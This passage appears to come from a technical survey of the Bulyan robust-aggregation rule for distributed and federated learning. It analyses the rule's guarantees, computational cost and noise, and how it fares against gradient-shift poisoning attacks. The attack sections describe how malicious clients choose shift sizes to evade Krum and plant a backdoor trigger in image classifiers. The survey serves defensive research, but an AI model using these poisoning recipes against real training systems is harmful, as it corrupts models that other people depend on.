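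The proof also uses resilience as if it limited the expected distance between A's output and the true gradient, but resilience only limits the distance between A's expected output and the true gradient. If the output is off by 10 to the left or to the right with equal probability, its expected value equals the true gradient, but its expected distance from the true gradient is 10.

Finally, the proof treats the selected gradients as independent and identically distributed. Krum's guarantee assumes this of the honest gradients it receives, but the assumption holds only on the first pass. Later passes use only the gradients left by earlier passes, which the attacker can influence. If the poisoned gradients all lie on one side, nearby honest gradients get better scores and are selected first, so the remaining honest gradients are skewed toward the other side.

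A form of the corollary can still be proved directly from the repaired bound. An honest worker's gradient equals the true gradient g on average, so the expected error of Bulyan's output in coordinate j is at most 2√(2(n − f)) · s_j. Adding up the squares over all coordinates gives

‖E[Bu] − g‖ ≤ 2√(2(n − f)) · σ

Bulyan therefore meets the first condition of (α, f)-resilience whenever the right-hand side is smaller than ‖g‖. The second condition, which limits the size of the output, holds because no output coordinate can exceed three times the largest honest value in absolute value. This argument does not depend on the base rule, so it still holds despite the two passes with too few gradients.

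The direct argument gives Bulyan its own angle rather than the base rule's. El Mhamdi and colleagues also state in their introduction that Bulyan's cone is no wider than its base rule's, but neither their proof nor the direct argument establishes this.

### How little noise the guarantee allows

Krum's guarantee requires η·σ < ‖g‖. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* calls this kind of requirement the variance-to-norm condition. Based on Corollary 1, it lists the same constant for Bulyan as for Krum. The table compares this constant with the one from the direct argument and the one listed for the coordinate-wise median.

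| Workers n | f | Bulyan, as listed | Bulyan, direct argument | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| 39 | 9 | 18.3 | 15.5 | 5.5 |
| 103 | 25 | 46.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 |

With 39 workers and the listed constant, the noise in an honest gradient must be less than 5.5% of the true gradient's length. A typical honest gradient would then point within about 3 degrees of the true direction. With 103 workers, the limit falls to 2.2%. The direct argument raises this limit to 4%, which is still strict.

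With the mini-batches used in Bulyan's original tests, the listed condition would hold only if the noise from a single image were less than about 0.5 times the length of the true gradient on MNIST and 0.6 times on CIFAR-10.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that the condition fails near convergence, but they argue that this rarely matters because practitioners stop training when test accuracy begins to fall. In their group's later measurements, Krum's condition failed at nearly every step of training, which weakens that defence.

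The condition is even harder to meet when workers add random noise to protect their data's privacy. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* proves that no rule can satisfy it everywhere in that case, because the noise remains when the true gradient vanishes. High dimension makes this worse. The classifier in the paper's experiments has 79,510 parameters, and the workers limit each example's gradient to a length of 2. Privacy noise of 0.001 per coordinate adds up to a length of 0.28. With 15 workers and f = 3, Bulyan's constant is 7.8, so the true gradient would have to be longer than 2.2, which is above the limit of 2.

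The paper proposes a relaxed version that requires the condition only while the true gradient is longer than a threshold. Training then provably reaches a point where the gradient is about as short as the threshold. The threshold rises with the noise.

Training can succeed even when the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The paper reports reasonable accuracy even in runs that violated the relaxed version. One explanation it offers is that the attacks in the experiments were weaker than the worst case. Good results under known attacks therefore do not show that Bulyan's guarantee applied.

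### Where newer criteria put the dimension

The (f, κ)-robustness criterion described earlier does not include the number of parameters. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* warns that the criterion therefore obscures how the error depends on dimension.

For example, that paper lists a coefficient of about 8.2 for the coordinate-wise median with 39 workers and f = 9, whatever the size of the model. The squared error is then at most 8.2σ², so the error is at most 2.9σ. Because σ = s√d, this bound is 2.9s for a model with one parameter and 2,900s for a model with a million.

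The √d factor can appear when error is measured differently. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) uses a linear criterion, without squares, and proves that a rule with coefficient κ in each coordinate has a coefficient of at most κ√d for whole vectors. It calls this a known limitation of coordinate-wise rules. The geometric median's coefficient does not depend on dimension under the same criterion, but Choudhary and colleagues give the geometric median a worst-case error of order √(εd). The two results are compatible because the first compares the error with the spread of whole gradients, which already grows with √d, while the second compares it with the spread in a single direction.

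The dimension also affects how small training can make the gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* shows that without momentum, the squared length of the true gradient may never fall below a level of order κσ², even if all honest workers draw from the same data. If every coordinate has the same spread s, that level is κds². With momentum, this part of the error disappears in the long run. This result fits an attack-free experiment on MNIST with 17 workers, similar data and one image per mini-batch. Robust rules did much worse than plain averaging, but momentum brought them close to it.

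The paper also proves that an error of order κσ² is unavoidable for some rules with coefficient κ. That makes the bound tight in σ, but it doesn't show that every rule must have an error that grows with √d. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* makes a similar point about an earlier lower bound on the error caused by differences in data. The proof of that lower bound uses examples with a single parameter, so it can't show whether a rule's error includes an avoidable factor in high dimension.

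The paper describes a stricter criterion to expose that loss, replacing the total spread with the variance in the direction where honest gradients vary most. If the noise is equal in all directions, the measure falls from ds² to s², and the permitted error falls by a factor of √d.

The gain is much smaller with few workers. Thirty honest gradients can differ from their average in at most 29 independent directions, so at least one of these directions contains at least 1/29 of the total spread. The permitted error can therefore fall by a factor of at most √29, or about 5.4, even if the model has a million parameters.

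## What Bulyan costs in computation and learning speed

Even when every worker is honest, the server takes longer to combine the gradients with Bulyan than with averaging, and the resulting update is noisier. Because of this noise, training may need more rounds or larger mini-batches.

### Counting the operations

If one run of the base rule costs C, El Mhamdi and colleagues put the cost of a Bulyan round at order

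(n − 2f)·C + d·n

The first term covers the passes of stage one and the second covers stage two. In stage two, the server can find the median of n values without sorting them by using the quickselect algorithm, which takes time proportional to n.

The computation Bulyan needs depends heavily on its base rule. With 39 workers and f = 9, Brute would have to compare about 212 million groups of gradients on the first pass alone. Krum needs far less computation, most of it to find the distances between gradients. The server can calculate these distances once and reuse them in every pass, because moving one gradient to the selection set doesn't change the distances between the others. Bulyan with Krum therefore takes on the order of n²d operations, the same as a single run of Krum, while averaging takes on the order of nd.

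With 39 workers, there are 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 pairs of gradients. Computing the squared distance between two gradients takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition per coordinate, or about three million operations in a model with a million parameters.

| Task (n = 39, f = 9, d = 1,000,000) | Operations |
|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.04 billion |
| All distances, calculated once | 2.2 billion |
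| All distances, recalculated on every pass | 27 billion |
| Stage two | About 0.2 billion |

Storing the distances cuts the number of operations by a factor of 12, but Bulyan still needs about 60 times as many as averaging. This ratio grows with the number of workers, not with the size of the model.

A worker training a fully connected network needs roughly six operations per parameter per example, or 0.8 billion for a mini-batch of 128. The server does about three times as much arithmetic as each worker, and the workers wait for it to finish. The server's relative workload is smaller for convolutional networks because they use each parameter at many positions in an image, so a gradient takes far more operations per parameter, while a distance still takes three.

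The number of operations Bulyan needs grows with n², which is easy to overlook when the number of workers is fixed. *SparseFed*, whose experiments combine updates from 100 clients per round, notes that Bulyan has the same asymptotic complexity as Krum but a "quite large" constant factor. With 100 clients there are 4,950 pairwise distances, and calculating them takes about 150 times as many operations as averaging the updates. A program that reran Krum from scratch on every pass, as the paper's pseudocode does, would calculate about 167,000 distances for f = 2. The experiments with Bulyan took about 20 times as long as those with SparseFed's own defence, so the paper leaves Bulyan out of many later comparisons.

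### Noisier updates

With 39 workers and f = 9, the original Bulyan averages three values per coordinate, although at least 30 workers are honest. If one honest value has standard deviation s, the average of three random honest values would have a standard deviation of 0.58s, compared with 0.16s for the average of all 39 when nobody attacks.

Bulyan does better than an average of three random values because its three values lie in the middle of the 21 selected, and the other 18 help determine where the middle is. If the noise is normal, the result has a standard deviation of about 0.28s, about the same as averaging a dozen random workers. Workers would need mini-batches about three times as large to get the noise as low as a plain average's.

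Much of this loss comes from stage one, which discards 18 of the 39 gradients. The coordinate-wise median of all 39 would have a standard deviation of only about 0.20s, equivalent to averaging 25 workers, so it is less noisy than Bulyan at this setting when nobody attacks.

Small mini-batches cause a further problem because the noise in real gradients can be lopsided. Suppose that one image in 50 contains a feature that affects a certain parameter, and all other images give this parameter a gradient of zero. With mini-batches of six images, only about 11% of workers get an image with the feature in a given round. The median and the values closest to it are then zero, so the model learns nothing about the feature. A plain average would include the few non-zero values. With mini-batches of 48, about 62% of workers get an image with the feature, and the median is no longer zero.

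### Training without an attack

El Mhamdi and colleagues measured the combined effect on learning speed by training their two image classifiers with Bulyan and with averaging. They used 39 honest workers but still set f to 9. They measured speed as the accuracy at a fixed epoch (250 for MNIST) and varied the mini-batch size from 1 to 48 on MNIST and from 24 to 96 on CIFAR-10.

Bulyan learned more slowly with small mini-batches, but the slowdown became small at 24 images per worker on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10. These are ordinary batch sizes, so Bulyan seems to slow learning only modestly when all workers draw from the same data. The attack experiments described earlier used 83 and 128 images, which helps explain why Bulyan matched the honest average there. The comparison counts epochs, so it leaves out the server's extra computing time.

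Bulyan can impair learning much more when clients hold different data. In a ten-class image task in *SparseFed*, each client had five images, all from one class. Without attackers, the undefended model reached 90% accuracy. Bulyan reached 80% with f = 2 and 24% with f = 10.

About ten of the 100 clients in a round had examples of any given class. The paper's version of Bulyan ends with a trimmed mean, which with f = 10 can remove all of those clients. This probably explains much of the collapse. Larger mini-batches would not help, because only those clients have the missing information.

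### Multi-Bulyan

El-Mhamdi and colleagues introduced multi-Bulyan in 2019 and revised it in 2021. They designed it to recover some of the lost speed by building the update from the averages it stores on each pass.

With 39 workers and f = 9, the first of its 19 passes averages 28 gradients and stores the result, while the last averages only ten. In each coordinate, the server then uses the single stored average closest to the median, so each coordinate of the update draws on 10 to 28 workers.

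El-Mhamdi and colleagues express the remaining slowdown as the number of rounds that averaging needs divided by the number that multi-Bulyan needs when all workers are honest. This ratio is (n − f)/n in their abstract, about (n − 2f)/n in their introduction and (n − 2f − 2)/n in their theorem. For n = 39 workers and f = 9, these come to 0.77, 0.54 and 0.49. The theorem's figure implies that multi-Bulyan needs about twice as many rounds as averaging. With f = 1, the theorem's ratio rises to 0.90, so the slowdown is small when the user expects few attackers.

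The proof treats the update as an average of n − 2f − 2 gradients, which is 19 here. That number is actually the number of passes, but the estimate is reasonable because 19 is also the midpoint between 10 and 28.

Damaskinos and colleagues instead give the square root of the theorem's ratio, which would be 0.70. The two formulas are consistent if they describe different quantities. When noise limits training, the error after T rounds with m gradients per update is roughly proportional to 1/√(mT). Halving m then doubles the number of rounds needed to reach a given error, which fits the linear ratio, but raises the error after a given number of rounds by a factor of only √2, which fits the square root. With large mini-batches, noise may hardly limit training, and the slowdown can be smaller than either ratio suggests.

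El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested multi-Bulyan without an attack by training a classifier with 431,080 parameters on Fashion-MNIST, using 11 workers, f = 2 and mini-batches of 5 to 50 images. Multi-Bulyan and multi-Krum came close to the accuracy of averaging, while the coordinate-wise median did noticeably worse. The researchers attribute the median's result to its keeping the equivalent of only one gradient. But if the noise is normally distributed, the median of 11 values is about as precise as an average of seven, so lopsided noise is a more likely cause. They recorded the best accuracy within 3,000 steps, not the number of steps needed, and did not test the original Bulyan.

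The theorem also states that multi-Bulyan requires computation of order d, whereas the experimental section gives order n²d. Both are correct, because the first treats the number of workers, n, as a constant. Under either formula, increasing the number of parameters, d, from a million to a billion multiplies the computation for distances by 1,000. Increasing the number of workers from 11 to 39 multiplies it by about 13, which the order-d formula doesn't show. The emphasis on d is understandable, since some other robust methods need computation that grows with d² or faster, which rules them out for large models.

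### Aggregation times on a GPU

El-Mhamdi and colleagues timed multi-Bulyan on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, using random vectors as gradients and the largest f allowed for each number of workers. The time grew with the square of the number of workers, as expected. They compared it with PyTorch's median function. The table lists the largest number of workers at which each rule was faster than that function.

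| Parameters | Multi-Krum | Multi-Bulyan |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 15 | 13 |
| 10,000,000 | 17 | 15 |

Multi-Bulyan can reportedly be faster than the median in realistic deployments, which often have fewer than 20 workers. A GPU computes the distances between gradients efficiently because it can do the many multiplications and additions in parallel. However, the GPU's on-chip memory limited multi-Bulyan to fewer than 24 workers, so there are no timings for the 39-worker setting.

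The comparison also depends on how well the median is programmed. Ordinary selection algorithms branch often, which slows a GPU down. *Garfield* presents a median function that largely avoids branching and tests it on the same type of GPU. With ten million parameters, this function took almost as little time as averaging, which took about 8 milliseconds for fewer than 15 workers. The time for Bulyan and multi-Krum again grew with the square of the number of workers. The apparent speed advantage over the median is thus due in large part to PyTorch's implementation of the median.

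### Whole training systems

Damaskinos and colleagues measured the effect on a complete system with 19 workers, one server and f = 4. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1.75 million parameters on CPUs, without an attack. Standard TensorFlow took 3 minutes and 9 seconds to reach half of its final accuracy. Multi-Krum took 19% longer, and Bulyan took 43% longer, about four and a half minutes in total.

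They attribute the delay entirely to computation, because even the median needed no extra updates with the mini-batches of 250 used in this test. Combining the gradients took 27% of the running time with multi-Krum and 52% with Bulyan. With mini-batches of 20, the median no longer reached the accuracy of averaging, but Bulyan still did.

Declaring more attackers made each round faster. With 19 workers, raising the declared number f from 1 to 4 reduces Bulyan's passes from 17 to 11 and leaves fewer values for stage two. The updates also become noisier. In this experiment, the time saved slightly outweighed the added noise for Bulyan, but not for multi-Krum.

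The server's share of the time falls when the gradients take longer to compute. Damaskinos and colleagues found that both rules scaled better with additional workers on ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier. In *Garfield*'s tests with the same model, robust aggregation accounted for less than 11% of the slowdown compared with an ordinary system, and communication for more than 75%. These are shares of the slowdown only, so the 11% is not directly comparable with the 52% above. *Garfield* also handles communication differently from standard TensorFlow, which adds delays unrelated to Bulyan.

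The more recent *FL-OA* timed the server's checks on updates separately from the final step of combining them. On CIFAR-10, combining took about as long for several robust rules as for averaging. The rules differed in how long their checks took, with Krum slower than *FL-OA*'s own method. The comparison did not include Bulyan, but Bulyan's distance calculations belong to the same time-consuming checking stage.

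### Hidden gradients and very large models

Bulyan requires much more computation if the server is not allowed to see the gradients. Clients may want to hide them because they can reveal training data. In secure multi-party computation, several machines calculate jointly on numbers split into shares that are meaningless on their own. Adding such numbers takes little computation, but comparing them takes a lot. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) therefore rates Krum, the trimmed mean and the usual way of computing the coordinate-wise median as poorly suited to this setting.

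Bulyan needs comparisons in both stages. Finding the median of 21 values takes at least 20 comparisons, so for a model with a million parameters, stage two alone would require at least 20 million secret comparisons per round.

Touat and colleagues avoid this overhead for the median by counting. The system announces a threshold, and each participant checks on its own machine whether its value is below that threshold, then submits a hidden 1 or 0. The sum shows which half of the range contains the median, and the next threshold splits that half again. Twenty rounds narrow the range by a factor of about a million. The experiments covered up to a million participants. The method works because each participant compares its own value with a public number. It would not carry over directly to Bulyan's first stage, where every distance involves the private gradients of two participants.

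Without such secrecy, the server may run short of memory before computing time becomes a problem. A gradient with a billion parameters takes 4 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. A server that averages can add each gradient to a running total and then delete it, but Bulyan must keep all the gradients until it has made its selection, which takes 156 gigabytes for 39 workers. Several machines can share this load if each stores one block of coordinates. Each machine computes its part of the 741 squared distances between pairs of gradients, and the machines add these parts together to select the gradients. Each machine can then run stage two on its own block.

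## Small shifts that pass both stages

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Bulyan only against their own attack, which puts the whole shift into one coordinate. A year later, in *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) tried an attack in which malicious workers move every parameter by a small amount, in the same direction round after round. Bulyan's guarantee allows a shift of about one s in every coordinate, and honest values routinely differ by that much.

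### Choosing the size of the shift

All f malicious workers send the same vector:

B[j] = V̄[j] + z · s_j, for every coordinate j

V̄ is the average honest gradient, s_j is the standard deviation of the honest gradients in coordinate j, and z sets the size of the shift. As in the single-coordinate attack, the attackers can estimate V̄ and s_j from gradients they compute on their own data. With 12 attackers, the estimated mean is typically off by about 0.3 standard deviations and the estimated standard deviation by about 20%. Özfatura and colleagues later found that attackers who knew only their own data did at least as much damage as those who knew everything.

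The attackers want the largest z at which B[j] is still likely to be the median. For that, more than half of the values must lie at B[j] or beyond it. The attackers supply f of these, so they need h honest workers who happen to lie even farther out:

h = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

The brackets mean rounding down. Baruch and colleagues then choose the largest z for which

Φ(z) < (n − h)/n

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above the mean.

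Their main setting has 51 workers, 12 of them malicious, which is the most Bulyan can tolerate. Here h = 26 − 12 = 14, the right-hand side is 37/51 ≈ 0.73, and z is about 0.6.

Bulyan takes the median only after stage one has discarded 24 of the 51 gradients, and all 24 may be honest. If they are, the selection set has 27 gradients, 12 malicious and 15 honest, so the attackers need only 14 − 12 = 2 honest workers with values beyond their own. The right-hand side rises to 25/27 = 0.93 and z to about 1.45. This more than doubles the shift that the attackers can hope to get through stage two.

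The formula allows slightly too large a shift, because only the honest values follow the normal distribution. A reviewer on the NeurIPS review page for *A Little Is Enough* (2019) writes the limit as (n − f − h)/(n − f), and Özfatura and colleagues use the same version. It gives z = 0.36 for all 51 workers and 1.11 for the selection set, so the allowance now triples.

Stage one also limits the shift. By the averaged distances used earlier, Krum selects a malicious gradient on its first pass for z up to 1.36, but all 12 copies get into the selection set only if z is at most 1. Even at z = 1, the malicious value is the median in about 71% of coordinates, assuming that the noise is normal and the 15 honest gradients in the set are a random sample. With 51 workers, Bulyan averages the three values closest to the median. In those coordinates, all three come from the attackers' 12 identical values,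 so Bulyan returns exactly what the attackers sent.

Without stage one, the malicious value would be the median in well under 1% of coordinates. Bulyan's output moves by about 0.9s per coordinate on average, compared with 0.4s for the coordinate-wise median of all 51 gradients.

### What the attack did to trained models

Baruch and colleagues used the same two classifiers as the Bulyan paper. They first had every worker send shifted values to a server that simply averaged them, to find out how large a shift a model can tolerate. The table shows the best accuracy in percent.

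| Shift in every coordinate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 59.6 |
| 0.5s | 89.0 | 28.4 |
| 1s | 82.4 | 20.9 |
| 1.5s | 77.8 | 17.5 |

Training on CIFAR-10 is much easier to disrupt than training on MNIST. Baruch and colleagues explain that workers' gradients converge on the right direction sooner for an easy task like MNIST, which leaves less noise to conceal an attack.

They then ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the workers malicious and z = 1. The falls in accuracy must be percentages of 59.6%, because accuracy cannot fall 66 percentage points from that level.

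| Rule | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66% | About 20% |
| Bulyan | 52% | About 29% |
| "Trimmed mean" | 45% | About 33% |
| Averaging | 28% | About 43% |

Krum's 20% is almost the same as the 20.9% from the runs in which every worker shifted its values by 1s, as we would expect if Krum returned the malicious vector in nearly every round.

The third row is the most informative about Bulyan. The rule that Baruch and colleagues call trimmed mean averages the n − 2f values closest to the median, so it skips Bulyan's first stage and applies the second to all the gradients. The original tests of Bulyan did not include this comparison. Against a small shift in every coordinate, the second stage did better alone than when combined with the first.

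Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the shift to 0.2s, but a single worker can still control the average. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the server's rule could reserve one worker for that attack and use the others for the small shift.

The four rules ranked in the same order on MNIST, with 12 malicious workers and z = 1.5. Based on averaged distances, Krum should have rejected any shift with z above 1.36 here, but Baruch and colleagues report that it selected the malicious vector. The calculation is therefore only a rough guide.

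Small shifts can also plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally except on inputs with a certain feature. The attackers train a copy of the model to respond to the feature, with a penalty for moving far from the honest average. They then limit every parameter to within z standard deviations of that average and send the result. With z = 0.2, they taught the CIFAR-10 model to assign images with a bright square in one corner to a class of their choice. Under Bulyan it did so for 84% of such images, while its accuracy on normal images fell from 59.6% to 51.9%. On MNIST the backdoor worked 99.9% of the time and lowered accuracy on normal images by less than one percentage point, which would have given little sign of an attack. Averaging again weakened the attack, which worked 7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 37% on MNIST.

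One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether these results were a tautology, since defences fail outside the assumptions of their proofs. The objection is partly right, because the attack doesn't refute Krum's theorem. With 51 workers and f = 12, the theorem requires the true gradient to be 23.5 times as large as the honest noise. A shift with z = 1 has length σ, so under that condition it would be at most 4% of the gradient and could do little harm. As explained earlier, however, the condition almost never holds during training, so the honest noise is nearly always large enough for the attack to work.

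### Where Krum stops the shift

Baruch and colleagues measured only final accuracy. In the revised version of their 2024 paper, Özfatura and colleagues also measured how much of the attack gets past each stage. They trained ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 700,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10. The 25 clients had similar data, and five were malicious. Bulyan needs at least 23 clients to tolerate five malicious ones. The clients used momentum, which should make the attack harder. Without malicious clients, the model reached 88.5% accuracy.

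The table shows results for different values of z. The second column is the escape ratio of stage one, which is the share of malicious gradients that enter the selection set. The third is the share of malicious coordinate values that also survive stage two. The other columns show accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| z | Pass stage one | Survive stage two | Bulyan | Multi-Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
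|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | 73 | 47.1 | 55.8 | 72.7 | 45.4 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 60 | 47.4 | 45.2 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 29 | 32.8 | 45.3 | 47.9 | 48.3 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 86.5 | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.5 |

The sudden change between z = 1 and z = 1.5 follows from the earlier limit on Krum for identical copies, σ·√((n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1)). A shift of z standard deviations in every coordinate has length zσ, so with 25 clients and f = 5, Krum prefers the malicious gradients as long as

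z ≤ √(22/14) = 1.25

Distances in high dimensions vary so little that nearly all the malicious gradients fall on the same side of this threshold. An attacker who knows n and f can calculate the threshold in advance and stay just below it.

Bulyan as originally described might have done worse at z = 1.5. It reruns Krum on a shrinking pool, and as honest gradients leave the pool, each malicious gradient needs fewer honest neighbours to fill its score. With k gradients left, including all five malicious ones, the threshold is √((k − 3)/(k − 11)), which rises above 1.5 when k falls to 17. If every distance is at its average, three of the five malicious gradients are selected in the remaining passes. None were selected in the experiment, which suggests that the software scored all the gradients once and kept the best 15. Repeated scoring, which earlier seemed a small advantage against identical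 copies, is therefore a disadvantage against shifts slightly above the initial threshold.

The gradual decline in the third column is also easy to predict. Özfatura and colleagues describe stage two as a trimmed mean, which here drops the five lowest and five highest of 15 values and averages the middle five. If the selection set contains all five malicious gradients and ten random honest ones, and the noise is normally distributed, the predicted survival rates for the three values of z are 71%, 59% and 32%. The measured rates are 73%, 60% and 29%.

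Bulyan did worst at z = 1, where only 29% of the malicious values survived. A malicious value that stage two drops still affects the output, because it is dropped in place of an honest value on the same side, which then stays in the average. Under the same assumptions, as z rises from 0.25 to 1, fewer malicious values survive but the output moves further, by roughly 0.2s, 0.4s and then 0.6s.

The last row is the strongest evidence for stage one. At z = 1.5, Krum's test removes the attack completely and Bulyan reaches 86.5%, while the median and the trimmed mean, which process each coordinate separately, stay below 50%, even at z = 2.

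### From a fifth of the clients to most of the average

The corrected version of Baruch and colleagues' formula gives z = 0.25 for 25 clients, five of them attackers. For this standard version of the attack, Özfatura and colleagues also report the impact ratio, the share of values in the final average that comes from malicious clients. With plain averaging, the impact ratio would be 20%, the same as the attackers' share of the clients.

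| Attack | Multi-Krum | Trimmed mean | Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard small shift | 28% | 33% | 73% |
| Min-Sum | 28% | 28% | 48% |
| Min-Max | 13% | 12% | 4% |

The first row is mostly arithmetic. Multi-Krum averages 18 gradients, and five out of 18 is 28%. The trimmed mean averages 15 values per coordinate, and five out of 15 is 33%. Bulyan averages only five, so the attackers can fill nearly the whole average. Every honest gradient that a rule discards by mistake increases the attackers' share, and Bulyan discards twice. (The paper gives an escape ratio of 88% for the same runs. With five malicious clients and five averaged values, the escape ratio and the impact ratio should be equal, so one of the two figures probably reflects a different way of counting.)

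A larger share of the average can let malicious clients do damage even when their vector is barely shifted. In the inner product manipulation attack, they send the average honest gradient multiplied by −0.4. Late in training, when the gradient is small compared with the noise, this vector lies close to the honest average and is hard to reject. If all five copies enter multi-Krum's average of 18, the update keeps its direction and about 61% of its length. If they made up 73% of Bulyan's average, the update would be close to zero. The measured accuracies of 83.8% for multi-Krum, 84.9% for the trimmed mean and 70.0% for Bulyan fit this pattern, though the difference is less extreme.

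Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's Min-Sum and Min-Max attacks choose a new z in every round. Min-Sum uses the largest shift that keeps the malicious vector's total distance to the honest gradients no greater than the largest such total for any honest gradient. Min-Max limits only the distance to the farthest honest gradient, which generally permits a larger shift.

Bulyan handles the larger shift better. Under Min-Max, multi-Krum removed more than half of the malicious gradients in stage one, and stage two removed most of the malicious values that were left, so the impact ratio fell to 4%. El Mhamdi and colleagues intended the two stages to work together in this way. Bulyan reached 67.2%, compared with 61.6% for multi-Krum alone and 42.9% for the trimmed mean. Its lead over multi-Krum is uncertain, though, because these are averages of three runs and multi-Krum's runs varied by about 12 percentage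 points. When clients held different data, multi-Krum led with 86.9%, followed by Bulyan with 82.2% and the trimmed mean with 18.0%.

### Pushing against the gradient

Baruch and colleagues' attack adds z standard deviations to every coordinate, regardless of which way the model is moving. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) choose the direction for each parameter separately. The attacker works out whether the parameter would rise or fall in the current round without an attack. One malicious client then sends the current model with every parameter moved the opposite way by the same amount λ, and the other malicious clients send nearly identical vectors to support it. A binary search again finds the largest λ that Krum accepts.

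Fang and colleagues designed this attack for Krum, but they also tried it on Bulyan because Bulyan uses Krum to fill its selection set. They trained a simple digit classifier on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, which is within Bulyan's limit of 24. Bulyan selected 60 gradients and averaged 20 values per coordinate. The classifier's error rate rose from 14% to 38%, or to 36% if the attacker knew only its own clients' data.

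If noise dominates the gradients, averaged distances allow λ to reach about 1.3s here. A value 1.3 standard deviations from the mean does not stand out in stage two, and one third of the selection set may share it. Still, this was one experiment with one dataset and one simple model. Fang and colleagues left Bulyan out of their main study because running Krum repeatedly takes too long.

### When clients hold different data

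Differences in client data give all of these attacks more room. *SparseFed* adds that a server that removes outliers may then remove honest users.

Özfatura and colleagues repeated their experiments with a different mix of image classes for each client. Bulyan's accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 86.0% without an attack, but it fell from 47.1% to 34.7% under the standard small shift and from 41.1% to 21.6% under Min-Sum. Testing on varied client data without an attack would therefore make Bulyan seem more secure than it is.

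*SparseFed* has a second objection. Rules such as Bulyan limit the error in one round, but an early error changes the model, which changes all later gradients, so small errors can compound. The paper bounds the total drift of the model by

Λ · (1 + d·c)^Λ · ρ

where ρ is the largest error an attacker can add per round, Λ is the sum of the learning rates and c measures how strongly a change in the model affects each coordinate of the gradient. For a single-layer classifier c is 1/4. A digit classifier of this kind has 7,850 parameters, so its drift can be up to about 2,000ρ when the learning rates add up to 1, and nearly 8 million ρ when they add up to 2.

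These numbers are far too large to predict what happens in training, and *SparseFed* says the bound may not be tight. Training a model whose loss has a single minimum would also tend to correct early errors instead of magnifying them.

### Does Bulyan limit the worst case?

Özfatura and colleagues conclude that Bulyan does not consistently improve on multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, but prevents complete failure when an attack gets past one of them. Their results clearly support the first claim. They tested ten attack variants, each with similar and with different data across clients. Bulyan was more accurate than both multi-Krum and the trimmed mean in four of the 20 cases and less accurate than both in eight.

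The second half rests mainly on an attack that Özfatura and colleagues designed themselves. Their hybrid sparse attack adds the standard small shift to almost all parameters but uses z = 1.5 for about 0.5% of them, chosen because the network is especially sensitive to them. If all coordinates have the same spread, the whole shift is only 0.27σ long, far below Krum's threshold. Under this attack, Multi-Krum's accuracy fell to about 16%, close to guessing, while Bulyan kept 31% to 41%, depending on how the attackers chose the parameters. Stage two does help here, because it can drop some of the larger values.

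The table shows each rule's average and lowest accuracy over the ten variants, in percent.

| Rule | Similar data, average | Similar data, lowest | Different data, average | Different data, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulyan | 54.9 | 31.3 | 41.9 | 9.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 56.6 | 14.5 | 52.8 | 9.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.6 | 33.9 | 40.6 | 10.0 |
| Median | 55.8 | 35.7 | 42.4 | 22.9 |

When workers have similar data, Bulyan's worst result is much better than multi-Krum's but slightly below the trimmed mean's. When their data differ, all three do no better than guessing in their worst case. The coordinate-wise median has the best worst case in both settings, and it doesn't need a value for f or as many workers as Bulyan. The averages are less informative because they depend on which attacks the researchers included.

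The other recent comparisons discussed earlier don't settle the matter, because each gave Bulyan too few clients, left out its second stage, or gave the other rules fewer clients.

Bulyan's advantage over multi-Krum also depends on the hybrid attacks. Without them and with similar data, the lowest accuracy is 55.1% for multi-Krum, 45.1% for the median, 42.9% for the trimmed mean and 41.1% for Bulyan.

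## Later attempts to remove the dimension factor

Bulyan's two stages discard so many honest values that a fifth of the clients can supply most of the final average. Özfatura and colleagues therefore tried replacing the second stage with a **clipped mean**, which keeps every value. In each coordinate, the server finds the range of the values that remain after excluding the f lowest and f highest. It then moves every value outside this range to the nearest end and averages all the values.

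In the earlier seven-worker example, the five selected values were −0.8, −0.1, 0.3, 1.1 and 60. Clipping changes −0.8 to −0.1 and 60 to 1.1, which gives an average of 0.46, compared with 0.43 for Bulyan. The two methods do about equally well against an extreme value. Clipping should help more against small shifts, because honest values near the edges still count toward the average.

The server can clip either before multi-Krum or after it, in place of Bulyan's second stage. Özfatura and colleagues tried both orders on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them malicious. The table shows accuracy in percent.

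| Attack and client data | Bulyan | Clipping after multi-Krum | Clipping before multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard small shift, similar data | 47.1 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| Hybrid sparse attack, similar data | 31.3 | 41.2 | 53.9 |
| Min-Sum, similar data | 41.1 | 48.1 | 82.9 |
| Min-Max, similar data | 67.2 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| Standard small shift, different data | 34.7 | 55.4 | 30.4 |
| Hybrid sparse attack, different data | 9.9 | 18.5 | 64.8 |
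| Min-Sum, different data | 21.6 | 38.1 | 52.1 |
| Min-Max, different data | 82.2 | 82.6 | 44.7 |

Clipping beats Bulyan in 13 of the 16 comparisons. The largest loss, 37.5 percentage points, occurs under Min-Max with different client data when the server clips first.

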